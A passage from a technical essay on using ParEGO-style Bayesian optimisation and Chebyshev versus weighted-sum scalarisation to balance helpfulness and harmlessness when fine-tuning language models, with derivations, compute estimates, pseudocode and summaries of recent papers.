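$$k^2\sqrt{\frac{n\,\gamma_T \ln T}{T}}$$

where $n$ is the number of design variables and $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ trials can reveal about the functions. Ignoring logarithms, halving the gap takes about four times as many trials.

The logarithms matter at small budgets, though. For three variables and a common choice of covariance, $\gamma_T$ grows like $(\ln T)^4$, so the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{(\ln T)^5/T}$. This expression rises until about 148 trials and does not fall below 1 until about 330,000. A real search can do much better than this upper limit, but the bound guarantees very little for a budget of fifty training runs.

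The proof also does not apply to ParEGO itself, because it assumes a separate Gaussian process for each objective and replaces expected improvement with either an optimistic estimate from each model or a random draw from it. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* says that ordinary Chebyshev weights lack such guarantees, and that the new function is almost the Chebyshev function with a different distribution of weights. Much of the difference therefore comes from how the algorithm draws its weights.

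In its experiments on test functions with 8, 16 and 24 variables, the new function did slightly better than a weighted sum, but the difference was hard to see when the front had hardly any dents. If the helpfulness–harmlessness front has no dents, random weights may be useful while the Chebyshev part adds little.

A second theorem covers any single-objective optimiser, which in principle includes a reinforcement-learning run. Running the optimiser separately on enough random weight vectors gives results that approach the whole front. For two objectives, the number of runs needed grows with the cube of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Avoiding these extra runs may be possible, but according to the paper it would most likely require changes to the algorithm.

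### One surrogate or one per objective

ParEGO fits a single model to merged scores, but it is also possible to model each objective separately and merge the predictions. Chugh argued for separate models in 2022, partly because the merged score can have a very different shape from the objectives it combines. For instance, the kink in the Chebyshev function moves whenever the weights change.

Chugh's tests covered four problems with at most five variables. Mo and colleagues compared separate models with a single model on 55 two-objective problems, each in versions with 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 variables. Separate models did better with up to five variables, and their advantage grew as the number of variables rose from two to five. The single model did better with 10 and 20 variables, and on some 20-variable problems the separate models did no better than random search.

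The problem in high dimensions may come from estimating expected improvement by sampling, not from having two models. The exact formula above applies to a single Gaussian process but not to separate models, so Mo and colleagues used 200 random samples for the separate models. When they used sampling with the single model too, it also did badly with many variables.

A search over three fine-tuning settings is well within the range where separate models for each objective performed better. Separate models also suit this problem because average helpfulness probably changes smoothly with the strength of the KL penalty, and a model of helpfulness stays valid when the weights change. BoTorch, a software library for Bayesian optimisation (searches guided by a statistical model), includes a modern version of ParEGO that models the objectives, combines them with a Chebyshev function, and computes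 expected improvement on the result. It also allows for noise.

Mo and colleagues also tested TPB, an algorithm that uses part of its budget to optimise each objective alone. It usually beat both versions of ParEGO, but their performance measure may have favoured TPB. The measure rewards getting at least one solution into the region between the best and worst values on the front, and single-objective searches help with that. In fine-tuning, the same approach would start with runs on helpfulness alone and harmlessness alone, which would also supply the best attainable values needed for a good reference point.

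### A whole run as one trial

ParEGO transfers to fine-tuning most directly when a trial is a complete training run. The design variables are settings that the developer fixes before the run, such as the reward mix, the KL strength $\beta$ and the learning rate. After the run, the developer measures the policy's average helpfulness and harmlessness on held-out prompts. The shortfalls in these two scores, after rescaling, are the values that ParEGO minimizes.

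ParEGO's weights are separate from the reward mix used in training. Within a run, the policy trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weight $m$ on helpfulness and $1-m$ on harmlessness. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes fixed, known weights of this kind. ParEGO applies its weight vector $w$ only to the final scores of completed runs, to decide which settings to try next.

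The weights $w$ and the mix $m$ can differ a lot. Suppose ParEGO draws $w = (0.3, 0.7)$, which puts most of the weight on harmlessness. If past runs became very harmless even when harmlessness made up only 40% of the reward, the next run might use $m = 0.6$. Such runs are plausible because a simple refusal already earns a high harmlessness score. If the developer set $m$ equal to the first weight in $w$, the procedure would not need a surrogate and would be an ordinary sweep over random mixes.

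This arrangement also limits the Chebyshev function to ranking policies that the runs have produced. Each run trains on a weighted sum, which a policy in a dent never maximises. A run may still end in a dent by accident, for instance because a low learning rate stopped it short, and ParEGO would then keep that policy. To aim for the dent, the developer would have to use the Chebyshev function inside the run.

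If the search also tunes the KL penalty weight $\beta$ but measures only the two rewards, it will tend to favour weak penalties, because they let both rewards rise further. The developer could keep $\beta$ fixed, treat the KL divergence as a third objective to minimise, or score the finished policies with different judges from those used in training.

A developer could also adjust the reward weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) did this for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, because the policy learned to be concise early, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. The method beat the fixed weightings it was tested against. It uses one training run instead of ParEGO's dozens, but ParEGO can also tune settings such as the learning rate.

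### Thirty-two runs before the first informed choice

With three design variables, the initial design takes $11 \times 3 - 1 = 32$ runs, and ParEGO doesn't use a surrogate model until they are complete. Lee and colleagues' separate policies, described earlier, took about 9 GPU hours each to train. At that rate, the initial design would take about 300 GPU hours, nearly three times the total for their sweep of eleven weight vectors.

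Current software starts with fewer trials. The R package mlr3mbo uses an initial design of $4d$ trials by default, according to its manual page, *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization via ParEGO*.

| Design variables | Initial runs, Knowles | Initial runs, mlr3mbo |
|---|---|---|
| Reward mix only | 10 | 4 |
| Reward mix and $\beta$ | 21 | 8 |
| Reward mix, $\beta$ and learning rate | 32 | 12 |

If only the reward mix varies, ParEGO is of little use, because Knowles's initial design would already contain ten different mixes, about as many as a full sweep. ParEGO makes more sense when several settings interact and a grid would be too large. For example, a grid with ten values for each of three settings would take 1,000 runs.

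Drawing weights at random also wastes some of a small budget. After eleven guided runs, on average about four of the eleven weight vectors will not have been drawn. After 22 runs, one or two will still be missing. Mo and colleagues describe the general procedure as working through a fixed list of weight vectors, which avoids the problem. The difference is negligible with 250 trials, but a developer with a few dozen training runs should probably use a fixed list.

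Whether 32 runs is too many depends on the size of each run. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained small add-on weights for up to 300 steps, and its runs took 15 to 40 minutes on average. Doing 32 of them one after another would take between 8 and 21 hours, so ParEGO is practical for research at that scale. The developer of a frontier model could not repeat the final training run 32 times, and would have to search on a smaller model and hope that the best settings carry over.

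### What happens inside one run

ParEGO reduces the number of trials, but not the number of reward-model calls within each trial. Suppose a run uses 20,000 prompts and samples four responses to each, and two reward models score every response. That takes $20{,}000 \times 4 \times 2 = 160{,}000$ calls per run, or about 5.1 million over 32 runs. Each run still counts as one ParEGO trial with two objective values.

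The compute needed for those calls depends on the judge. A scalar reward model processes each response once, which takes roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At 500 tokens per call, all 160,000 calls would take about 50 minutes on a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

A judge that reasons in writing before giving a score needs more compute. At 1,000 tokens each, its 160,000 judgements come to 160 million tokens, compared with 40 million for the policy's 80,000 responses at 500 tokens each. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the language-model judge needed an extra GPU for every run. Human labels cost far more. At one minute per judgement, 160,000 of them would take about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person.

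ParEGO is a poor fit for use inside a single training run, with each response treated as a trial. A budget of 250 trials would cover only 0.3% of the run's 80,000 responses. A Gaussian process fitted to all of them would need a covariance matrix with 6.4 billion entries, about 50 gigabytes, and would have to process it again at every step. Approximations could shrink the matrix, but the number of design variables would still be a problem, because training adjusts millions or billions of network weights and Knowles's test functions had at most eight variables. Reinforcement learning also gets a direction of improvement for all those weights from each batch of responses, while a Gaussian process gets nothing comparable from a single merged score.

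The part of ParEGO that uses a surrogate model therefore belongs outside the training run. The random weights and the Chebyshev function don't need the surrogate, so a developer could use them inside a run.

### Cheaper trials

Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, ran a search of this type around reinforcement learning from human feedback. They searched over weights that spread a response's reward across its individual words. They used a Gaussian process to choose the weights, trained the policy on the resulting reward, and scored each choice by the average reward on separate data. The search had one objective, so it did not trade off helpfulness against harmlessness.

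Running 25 trials was feasible only because each was cut to 80 training samples. When the search combined two methods of spreading the reward, the best policy scored 6.58 on a helpfulness dataset, compared with 5.94 for ordinary training without a search. With three methods, the score fell to 5.74. This may be because 25 short trials are too few for the larger search, or it may be due to chance.

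Short trials are riskier with two objectives. If harmlessness rises early because refusals are easy to learn, and helpfulness rises later, a short run understates what a helpfulness-heavy mix can achieve. Koo and colleagues also continued training from the best policy so far instead of starting over. This saves compute, but a trial's result then depends on earlier trials as well as its own settings, which a standard Gaussian process can't represent.

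Merging models avoids most of the training. A developer trains one policy for each goal and then averages the policies' weights in different proportions. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, searched over such merges of models for instruction following, mathematics and code. Creating and testing one merge took 4 to 9 minutes on a single GPU. After a small initial design, their main method had 100 more trials, and for each it chose the merge with the highest expected gain in hypervolume.

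The guided search found a larger hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons on held-out test questions. With a single mixing proportion, the two were nearly equal, and random search was slightly ahead for one model family (0.0664 against 0.0659). The largest gains came when the merge had more settings. For a three-model merge with eight settings, the guided search reached 0.0634 and random search 0.0289. The guided search had 4 to 18 more trials than random search's 100 because of its initial design, but such a small difference is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

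Agarwal and colleagues also tried a modern form of ParEGO on the two-model merges. It beat the hypervolume method on four of six types of merge and lost on the other two, always by small margins. Both methods generally beat random search. These results suggest that using a surrogate to guide the search matters more than choosing between random Chebyshev weights and optimizing hypervolume directly.

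Merging can work poorly when each model has trained on only one objective. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics specialist with a coding specialist. As the coding model's share grew, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no intermediate merge matched both specialists. When each model had trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two subjects, the merges stayed strong over a wide range of proportions. A policy trained only to be helpful and one trained only to be harmless could easily be as incompatible as the two specialists, so it would be safer to merge policies trained on mixed rewards.

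Kim and colleagues also used merges as stand-ins for training runs. For modest amounts of fine-tuning, a merge behaves roughly like a model trained on the corresponding mixture of data, so testing merges can narrow down which mixtures are worth a full training run. If the same held for mixtures of rewards, ParEGO could use merges for its early trials and save full training runs for the most promising settings.

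Kulkarni and colleagues removed the training run. They controlled a language model through an adapter, a small modification to its weights, with as few as one to four adjustable numbers. Bayesian optimisation chose these numbers directly. In each trial, they loaded an adapter and counted how many mathematics problems the model solved. They compared this method with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

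The search used about 30% of GRPO's computation and matched or exceeded its gains. When the model always gave its most likely answer, the search passed GRPO's final accuracy after 2,000 responses on average, while GRPO used 101,000. The search had this advantage partly because it optimised this accuracy directly, which GRPO could not do. On randomly sampled answers, the search led by an average of only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points for the four general-purpose base models on the two main benchmarks.

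Replacing the answer checker with two reward models would make fine-tuning close to the kind of problem Knowles designed ParEGO for, with very few variables and no gradients. This approach would work only if four numbers are enough to control how a policy trades helpfulness against harmlessness. Kulkarni and colleagues' results come from mathematics, where a small change may mostly bring out an ability the model already has. Learning which requests to refuse, and how to stay useful while refusing, could take many more than four numbers.

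## Merging average rewards or merging the rewards of each response

If policies can be random, the usual argument for using the Chebyshev function inside a training run fails. The argument is that weighted sums miss policies in a dent of the front, such as C in the earlier example. But choosing between A and B at random for each conversation gives average rewards of (0.55, 0.55), which beats C. At equal weights, this mixture has a Chebyshev value of 0.225, compared with 0.25 for C, so the Chebyshev function would not select C either.

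*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a similar case, adapted from an example White published in 1982. Three actions bring rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the third is Pareto optimal among policies that repeat one action, but choosing between the first two at random averages (1.5, 1.5).

Language models sample their responses, so they are already random policies. Whether C is worth having then depends on whether the developer merges the average rewards of the whole policy or the two rewards of each response.

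### Why average rewards leave no dents

If $\rho(x)$ is the share of conversations that start with prompt $x$, a policy's average reward on objective $i$ is

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_x \rho(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

A policy's average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. Mixing two policies in any proportion therefore mixes their average rewards in the same proportion, so every point on the straight line between two achievable outcomes is also achievable. This makes the set of achievable averages convex. Qiu and colleagues proved that, for decision problems with finitely many states and actions, the set is also a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so the result covers it for any finite set of prompts.

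A straight line can touch a convex set at any point on its upper-right edge without cutting into the set. The line's slope gives the weights at which that point maximises the weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues showed that a stochastic policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* concludes that searching for the full Pareto front is necessary only when policies must be deterministic. Otherwise, it is enough to find the policies that maximise weighted sums and mix neighbouring ones.

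Some products make the model deterministic by always choosing the most likely next token. The dents then return if there is only one prompt. With many prompts they mostly disappear again, because a deterministic policy can answer some prompts like A and others like B. If 1,000 equally common prompts all offer the same trade-off, this gives 1,001 evenly spaced outcomes on the line from A to B, including (0.55, 0.55).

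### What happens on a flat side

The theorem guarantees less control than it seems to. The mixtures of A and B form a straight front like the one discussed earlier, so a weighted sum reaches the half-and-half mixture only at equal weights, where it ties for best with infinitely many other mixtures. A training run could return any of them.

For a helpfulness weight $w$ between 1/9 and 8/9, the Chebyshev function selects only the mixture with a helpfulness of $0.1 + 0.9w$. A weight of 2/3 gives (0.7, 0.4), a policy that behaves like A five-sevenths of the time. Both functions cover the whole front for random policies, so the advantage that Qiu and colleagues claim for the Chebyshev function there is control over which mixture is selected.

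The flat sides of a real front may be short. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a policy on the edge between two neighbouring corners needs to randomise in at most one state. When the model gives one response per prompt, each state is a prompt, so moving along an edge changes the behaviour on only one prompt. If thousands of prompts have different exchange rates between helpfulness and harmlessness, the front consists of thousands of tiny edges, and a weighted sum can move along it in small steps. The long flat side between A and B comes from assuming the same exchange rate for every prompt.

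### One optimum for each weight vector

The KL penalty removes the ties altogether. For a single prompt and a weighted sum of rewards, the earlier formula for the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,w \cdot r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_w(x)}$$

where $w \cdot r$ is the weighted sum of the rewards and $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for $w \cdot r$ and putting the result into the training objective gives

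$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[w \cdot r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_w(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_w$, so each weight vector has exactly one optimal policy. The penalty creates no new dents, because the KL divergence of a mixture is at most the average of its parts' divergences.

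How much control this gives depends on $\beta$. Suppose A and B are two responses to one prompt, with the rewards in the earlier table, and the starting model gives each half the time. Under a weighted sum, the trained policy gives A with probability $\sigma\big(0.7(2w-1)/\beta\big)$. To get A five-sevenths of the time, the developer needs a helpfulness weight of 0.631 at $\beta = 0.2$, 0.513 at $\beta = 0.02$, and 0.5007 at $\beta = 0.001$, the value Bai and colleagues used. At that last value, an error of 0.01 in the weight would make the policy give almost only A or almost only B. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves more generally that as the penalty weakens, nearly all the probability moves to the best response for the training weights, and the policy becomes less useful to anyone with other weights.

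### The Chebyshev optimum is also a weighted-sum optimum

With its sign flipped so that higher is better, the Chebyshev objective on average rewards is

$$\max_\pi\; \min_i\; w_i\big(J_i(\pi) - z_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The smallest number in a list is also the smallest weighted average of the list. The minimum over objectives can therefore become a minimum over a second weight vector $v$:

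$$\max_\pi\; \min_v\; \sum_i v_i w_i\big(J_i(\pi) - z_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For a fixed $v$ this expression is concave in the policy, and for a fixed policy it is linear in $v$. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places:

$$\min_v\; \Big\{ \max_\pi \Big[\sum_i v_i w_i J_i(\pi) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big] - \sum_i v_i w_i z_i \Big\}$$

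The inner problem is now ordinary training on a weighted sum of the rewards. Its solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\big(\sum_i v_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$, so the Chebyshev optimum also optimizes a weighted sum with weights proportional to $v_i w_i$, where the developer fixes $w$ and training finds $v$.

Finding $v$ is easy in theory because the outer problem is convex and, with two objectives, has a single unknown. The derivative of the function being minimized with respect to $v_i$ is minus the weighted shortfall on objective $i$, so each descent step shifts weight to the objective with the larger weighted shortfall. The search stops when the weighted shortfalls are equal or one objective has all the weight.

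In the example with two responses, Chebyshev weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give A five-sevenths of the time at both $\beta = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.02$. The equivalent weighted sum puts about 0.75 on helpfulness in the first case and 0.53 in the second. The developer can leave the Chebyshev weights alone because $v$ absorbs the change. (The equivalent sum also has a stronger KL penalty, about 0.38 and 0.044, because the products $v_i w_i$ add up to less than one. Subtracting the penalty from each reward before weighting avoids this.)

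Without any penalty, the weights may not identify the policy. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the function to minimise over the weights is then piecewise linear, and that adding an entropy term, which rewards randomness, makes it smooth. In the example, the piecewise linear function has its lowest point at a kink where A and B tie, and the weights there don't determine the right mixture of the two.

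*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) uses the same derivation while the model generates a response. The method samples several candidate continuations, estimates how each would affect every reward, solves for the worst-case weights, and keeps the candidate with the best weighted value. It therefore balances the rewards separately for each prompt and partial response, not across all conversations.

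Their objective has no preference weights, as in max-min RLHF, which maximises the lowest average reward. Maximising the lowest average reward is the same as using the Chebyshev function with equal weights and the same target for every reward, apart from a change in the size of $\beta$. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) suggests a shortcut, finding the least favourable reward and training on it alone, but this does not work in general. With A and B equally likely at the start and $\beta = 0.2$, training on helpfulness alone gives A 97% of the time and lowers average harmlessness to 0.22. Training on harmlessness alone does the reverse. The max-min solution is the starting policy, with an average of 0.55 on both rewards, and $v$ is split evenly between them.

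Optimizing other curved functions of the average rewards also reduces to optimizing weighted sums. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) measure how far a policy's average rewards are from a target set and solve a series of weighted-sum problems to reduce that distance. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) alternates between updating the linear weights and improving the policy, with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its previous version.

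With this reduction, a developer who already has an optimal policy for each reward can get the optimal policy for the weighted sum without further training, as Xiong and Singh do. The developer raises each policy's probabilities to the power of its reward's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales. This works because the exponent in the formula for the optimal policy is linear in the rewards, and it fails when the developer merges the rewards of each response non-linearly.

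### Claims that weighted sums provably fail

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* says that fixed linear weights provably miss non-convex parts of the front, citing *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. But the survey makes an exception for random policies, and language models are random policies. The paper argues correctly that a moving straight line touches only the convex hull of the outcomes, but the set of achievable average rewards is already convex, so its front has no non-convex parts. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes a claim similar to the paper's about alignment, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) makes one about reinforcement learning in general.

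*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested the deterministic case with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and ends up always taking the best one. The experiments used eleven weight vectors in small environments. Linear weights had trouble finding solutions in the concave parts of the front. The Chebyshev function found several of them but still missed part of the front.

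A better argument is that the policies one network can represent need not form a convex set, so their front could have dents. The theorem is about mixing probabilities, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* also points out that the map from a network's parameters to its average rewards is highly non-linear. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) attributes irregular results with linear weights in language-model alignment to this non-linearity.

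Such dents probably matter little for average rewards. A developer can host two trained models and send each conversation to one of them at random, which produces the exact mixture and beats anything in a dent between them. This requires running two models, but a single large network can often come close, for instance by opening with a refusal half the time and continuing consistently with whichever opening it sampled.

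A limited network also weakens the case for the Chebyshev function. Swapping the maximum and the minimum requires a convex set of policies. Without one, the search over $v$ may jump between policies on either side of a dent and never find the one inside it. Minimising the Chebyshev function directly could find that policy, but only if the optimiser reaches the global optimum, which training does not guarantee. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that the guarantees of a related theory, about steering average rewards towards a target set, do not carry over directly to neural policies trained with approximate value estimates.

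Imperfect optimisation is the more likely reason for weighted sums to do badly in practice. Lu and Jiang (2026), two of the researchers behind the dynamic-weighting paper, are more cautious about the theory in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, where they write that linear weights can recover the full front in principle, but under strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. Their analysis suggests that training can stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives. This is more likely when the policy rarely produces the best response, when that response has a low merged score, or when the gradients from its tokens cancel out. All of these problems can occur without a dent in the front. If changing the weights during training improves the results, it may have helped the optimiser past a stall, so the improvement is not evidence that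 the front is concave.

### Scoring each response on its own

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* also objects that a weighted sum allows a high helpfulness score to offset a severe safety violation. The convexity theorem does not answer this objection, and the Chebyshev function on averages has the same problem across conversations. Suppose that, for a harmful request, A complies, B refuses and C gives a limited answer with safety advice. An equal mixture of A and B has good averages, but half of its responses are harmful and the other half are unhelpful, and refusing one user does not undo the harm of giving another user the instructions.

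The alternative is to apply the Chebyshev function to each response and then average the results:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\Big[\max_i\; w_i\big(z_i - r_i(x,y)\big)\Big] + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Every response from A or B now scores 0.4, so their mixture also scores 0.4, and C wins with 0.25.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the standard names for the two methods. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) averages the rewards first and then merges them. *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) merges the rewards of each complete outcome and then averages the results. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can change which policy is best under the Chebyshev function.

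Under a KL penalty, merging average rewards and merging the rewards of each response shift the model in opposite directions. The table uses equal Chebyshev weights and a starting model that gives A, B and C each a third of the time.

| $\beta$ | Share of C, merging averages | Share of C, merging each response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 13% | 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

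Merging the rewards of each response lowers both average rewards here, from 0.533 at the start to almost 0.5 as the model comes to give response C almost every time. A developer who tracked only the two averages would think that training had gone wrong. Lu and Jiang derived a rule that predicts the decline: for a small training step, the change in an objective's average reward is proportional to the covariance between that reward and the merged score. When the three responses are equally likely, this covariance is about −0.0017 for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

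*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) quotes a rule from the survey literature for choosing between the two forms. Averaging first is suitable when a policy "will be used many times" and its rewards accumulate across uses, and merging first is suitable otherwise. An assistant is used many times, but good service to one person does not offset serious harm to another. This favours merging the rewards of each response for harmful requests. For matters of style, such as how often the assistant adds a caution, only the averages may matter.

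Merging the rewards of each response can also make learning harder. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, trained a small policy to write programs that had to pass 60 checks. One reward was 1 if a program passed every check and 0 otherwise, which amounts to an equal-weight Chebyshev score for pass-or-fail checks. Training with this reward never reached a 90% success rate within 512,000 sampled programs, because all failing programs received the same reward. Training with the fraction of checks passed, which is a weighted sum, reached 90% in 7 of 15 runs. On one task, however, the weighted sum led to policies that passed 98% of the checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check. Reward models give graded scores, so the Chebyshev score would rarely be this uninformative, but the weighted sum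 could still hide a persistent failure.

A more serious problem occurs on prompts where no response can reach one of the targets. Suppose a request has no answer that is both safe and useful. A refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness, and a harmful but clumsy answer scores 0.15 and 0.2. At equal weights, the refusal's largest weighted shortfall is 0.45 and the harmful answer's is 0.425, so the Chebyshev function selects the harmful answer, even though it scores only 0.05 higher on helpfulness and 0.7 lower on harmlessness. ParEGO's small extra term does not change the result. A weighted sum selects the refusal at any helpfulness weight below 0.93. Chebyshev weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness would also fix this case, and so would a lower helpfulness target for such prompts, but the developer would have to know which prompts need the change.

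Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can involve effects on several timescales, and that optimising for only one timescale is not enough. Their example is toxic exposure, where a single large dose and a long series of small ones both cause harm. A developer could similarly penalise severe harm in each response and use average rewards to control the overall refusal rate.

The Chebyshev score of each response is an ordinary scalar reward, so when the weights change, the developer only has to recompute it from the same two rewards. Merging average rewards also requires finding a new $v$ to match each new $w$, and that $v$ depends on how the policy behaves over many prompts.

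## Drawing new weights while one policy trains

A developer can draw new weights for every prompt with almost no extra computation. But unless the policy receives the weights as input, it learns a single compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness instead of a Pareto front.

### What a policy learns from weights it cannot see

Suppose the training loop draws a new helpfulness weight $w$ for each prompt and rewards the policy with the weighted sum. Averaged over the draws, a response earns

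$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,r_2\big] = \bar{w}\,r_1 + (1-\bar{w})\,r_2$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. Uniform draws therefore train the same policy as fixed equal weights. Even single updates hardly differ, since the average weight in a batch of 64 prompts is usually within about 0.04 of one half.

ParEGO draws its weights at random but keeps every past trial, so a later draw can't undo an earlier result. Fine-tuning, however, updates the same network at every step, so training with new weights can undo what the policy learned with earlier ones.

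The Chebyshev function averages out too, but to a curved function instead of a sum. Take a response with positive shortfalls $a$ on helpfulness and $b$ on harmlessness. The weighted shortfalls $wa$ and $(1-w)b$ are equal at $w = b/(a+b)$. Harmlessness has the larger one below that weight and helpfulness above it, so uniform draws give

$$\int_0^{\frac{b}{a+b}} (1-w)\,b\;dw + \int_{\frac{b}{a+b}}^1 w\,a\;dw \;=\; \frac{a^2+ab+b^2}{2(a+b)}$$

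This function still favours balance, though less than the Chebyshev function does. A balanced response with shortfalls $(s, s)$ beats extreme responses with shortfalls $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ if $s$ is below 1/2 under an equal-weight sum, below 2/3 under the averaged function, and below 1 under the equal-weight Chebyshev function.

For the three responses in the earlier examples, the averaged function is 0.375 for C and about 0.406 for both A and B, so a policy that isn't given the weights learns to produce C every time. A policy that is given them would switch to A when $w$ is above 8/13 and to B when it is below 5/13, which would lower the average Chebyshev value from 0.375 to 0.194.

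Merging average rewards doesn't help, because the same formula applies with the policy's average shortfalls as $a$ and $b$. The policy still ends up with a single pair of averages.

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma et al., 2024) describes the same effect in ordinary preference data. If half the annotators give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, a policy trained on their pooled rewards is optimal for a weight of 0.5, which none of them chose.

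### Letting the policy see the weights

A preference-conditioned policy, written $\pi(y \mid x, w)$, can learn a different behaviour for each weight vector. Training maximises its average score over the weights:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, w)}\big[s_w(r(x,y))\big]$$

minus the usual KL penalty. Here $p$ is the distribution of the weights and $s_w$ the rule for merging the rewards, either a weighted sum or the Chebyshev score with its sign flipped.

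One training step with a Chebyshev score could look like this:

```
for each prompt x in the batch:
    draw w1 from p;  w2 = 1 - w1
    x_w = "Helpfulness: {w1}, Harmlessness: {w2}. " + x
    sample responses y[1], ..., y[G] from policy(. | x_w)
    for each response y[g]:
        d1 = z1 - helpfulness_reward(x, y[g])
        d2 = z2 - harmlessness_reward(x, y[g])
        score[g] = -max(w1*d1, w2*d2) - rho*(w1*d1 + w2*d2)
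    for each response y[g]:
        advantage[g] = score[g] - mean(score)
update the policy: raise the probability of responses with positive
    advantage, lower the others, and apply the KL penalty
```

The reward models score each response using the original prompt, without the weights. All the responses to a prompt share one weight vector, because comparing responses across weights would reinforce some of them just for having weights that allow higher scores. For example, if responses exist all along a straight front from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and both targets are 1, the best possible score at weight $w$ is $-w(1-w)$, which is −0.09 at $w = 0.1$ and −0.25 at $w = 0.5$.

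In theory, any $p$ that covers all the weights gives the same result, because improving the policy at one weight vector doesn't have to make it worse at another. Zhong and colleagues prove that this kind of training recovers almost the whole Pareto front, both for weighted sums and for the Chebyshev function applied to average rewards. The proof assumes that the network can represent every distribution over responses and that training reaches the optimum.

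Real networks share most of their parameters across reward weights, so some averaging remains. Lee and colleagues show that a policy that does not use its weight input is trained on each of two rewards at half strength, while the KL penalty stays at full strength. Halving the KL coefficient would correct for this. Their conditioned policy improved when they did so, which suggests that it had not fully learned to use the weights. But they also let the policy move further from the starting model in those runs, which may explain part of the gain.

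### The running estimate that average rewards need

The pseudocode combines the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards for each response. Combining average rewards instead is harder, because the training loop must determine which objective has the larger average weighted shortfall under the weights just drawn.

A single response can't show which objective is further behind on average. At equal weights, a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has an average shortfall of 0.45 on both objectives and needs no correction. But a single A makes harmlessness look far behind (a shortfall of 0.8, against 0.1 for helpfulness), and a single B makes helpfulness look just as far behind.

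The developer needs a running estimate of both mean rewards for each region of weights. With eleven regions and 64 responses per training step, each region gets about six responses. If a reward varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a six-response average is about 0.4. Averaging over 20 training steps reduces it to about 0.09, but most of the data then comes from older versions of the policy. With three objectives and weights spaced 0.1 apart, there are 66 regions, so each gets about one response per training step.

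A learned estimate could share information between nearby weights. Lee and colleagues train a separate output of the network for each objective to predict that objective's reward from the prompt and the weights. They use these predictions to reduce noise in training on a weighted sum, but averaging them over many prompts would also estimate the mean reward at any $w$.

### Merging separate policies, or training the merge

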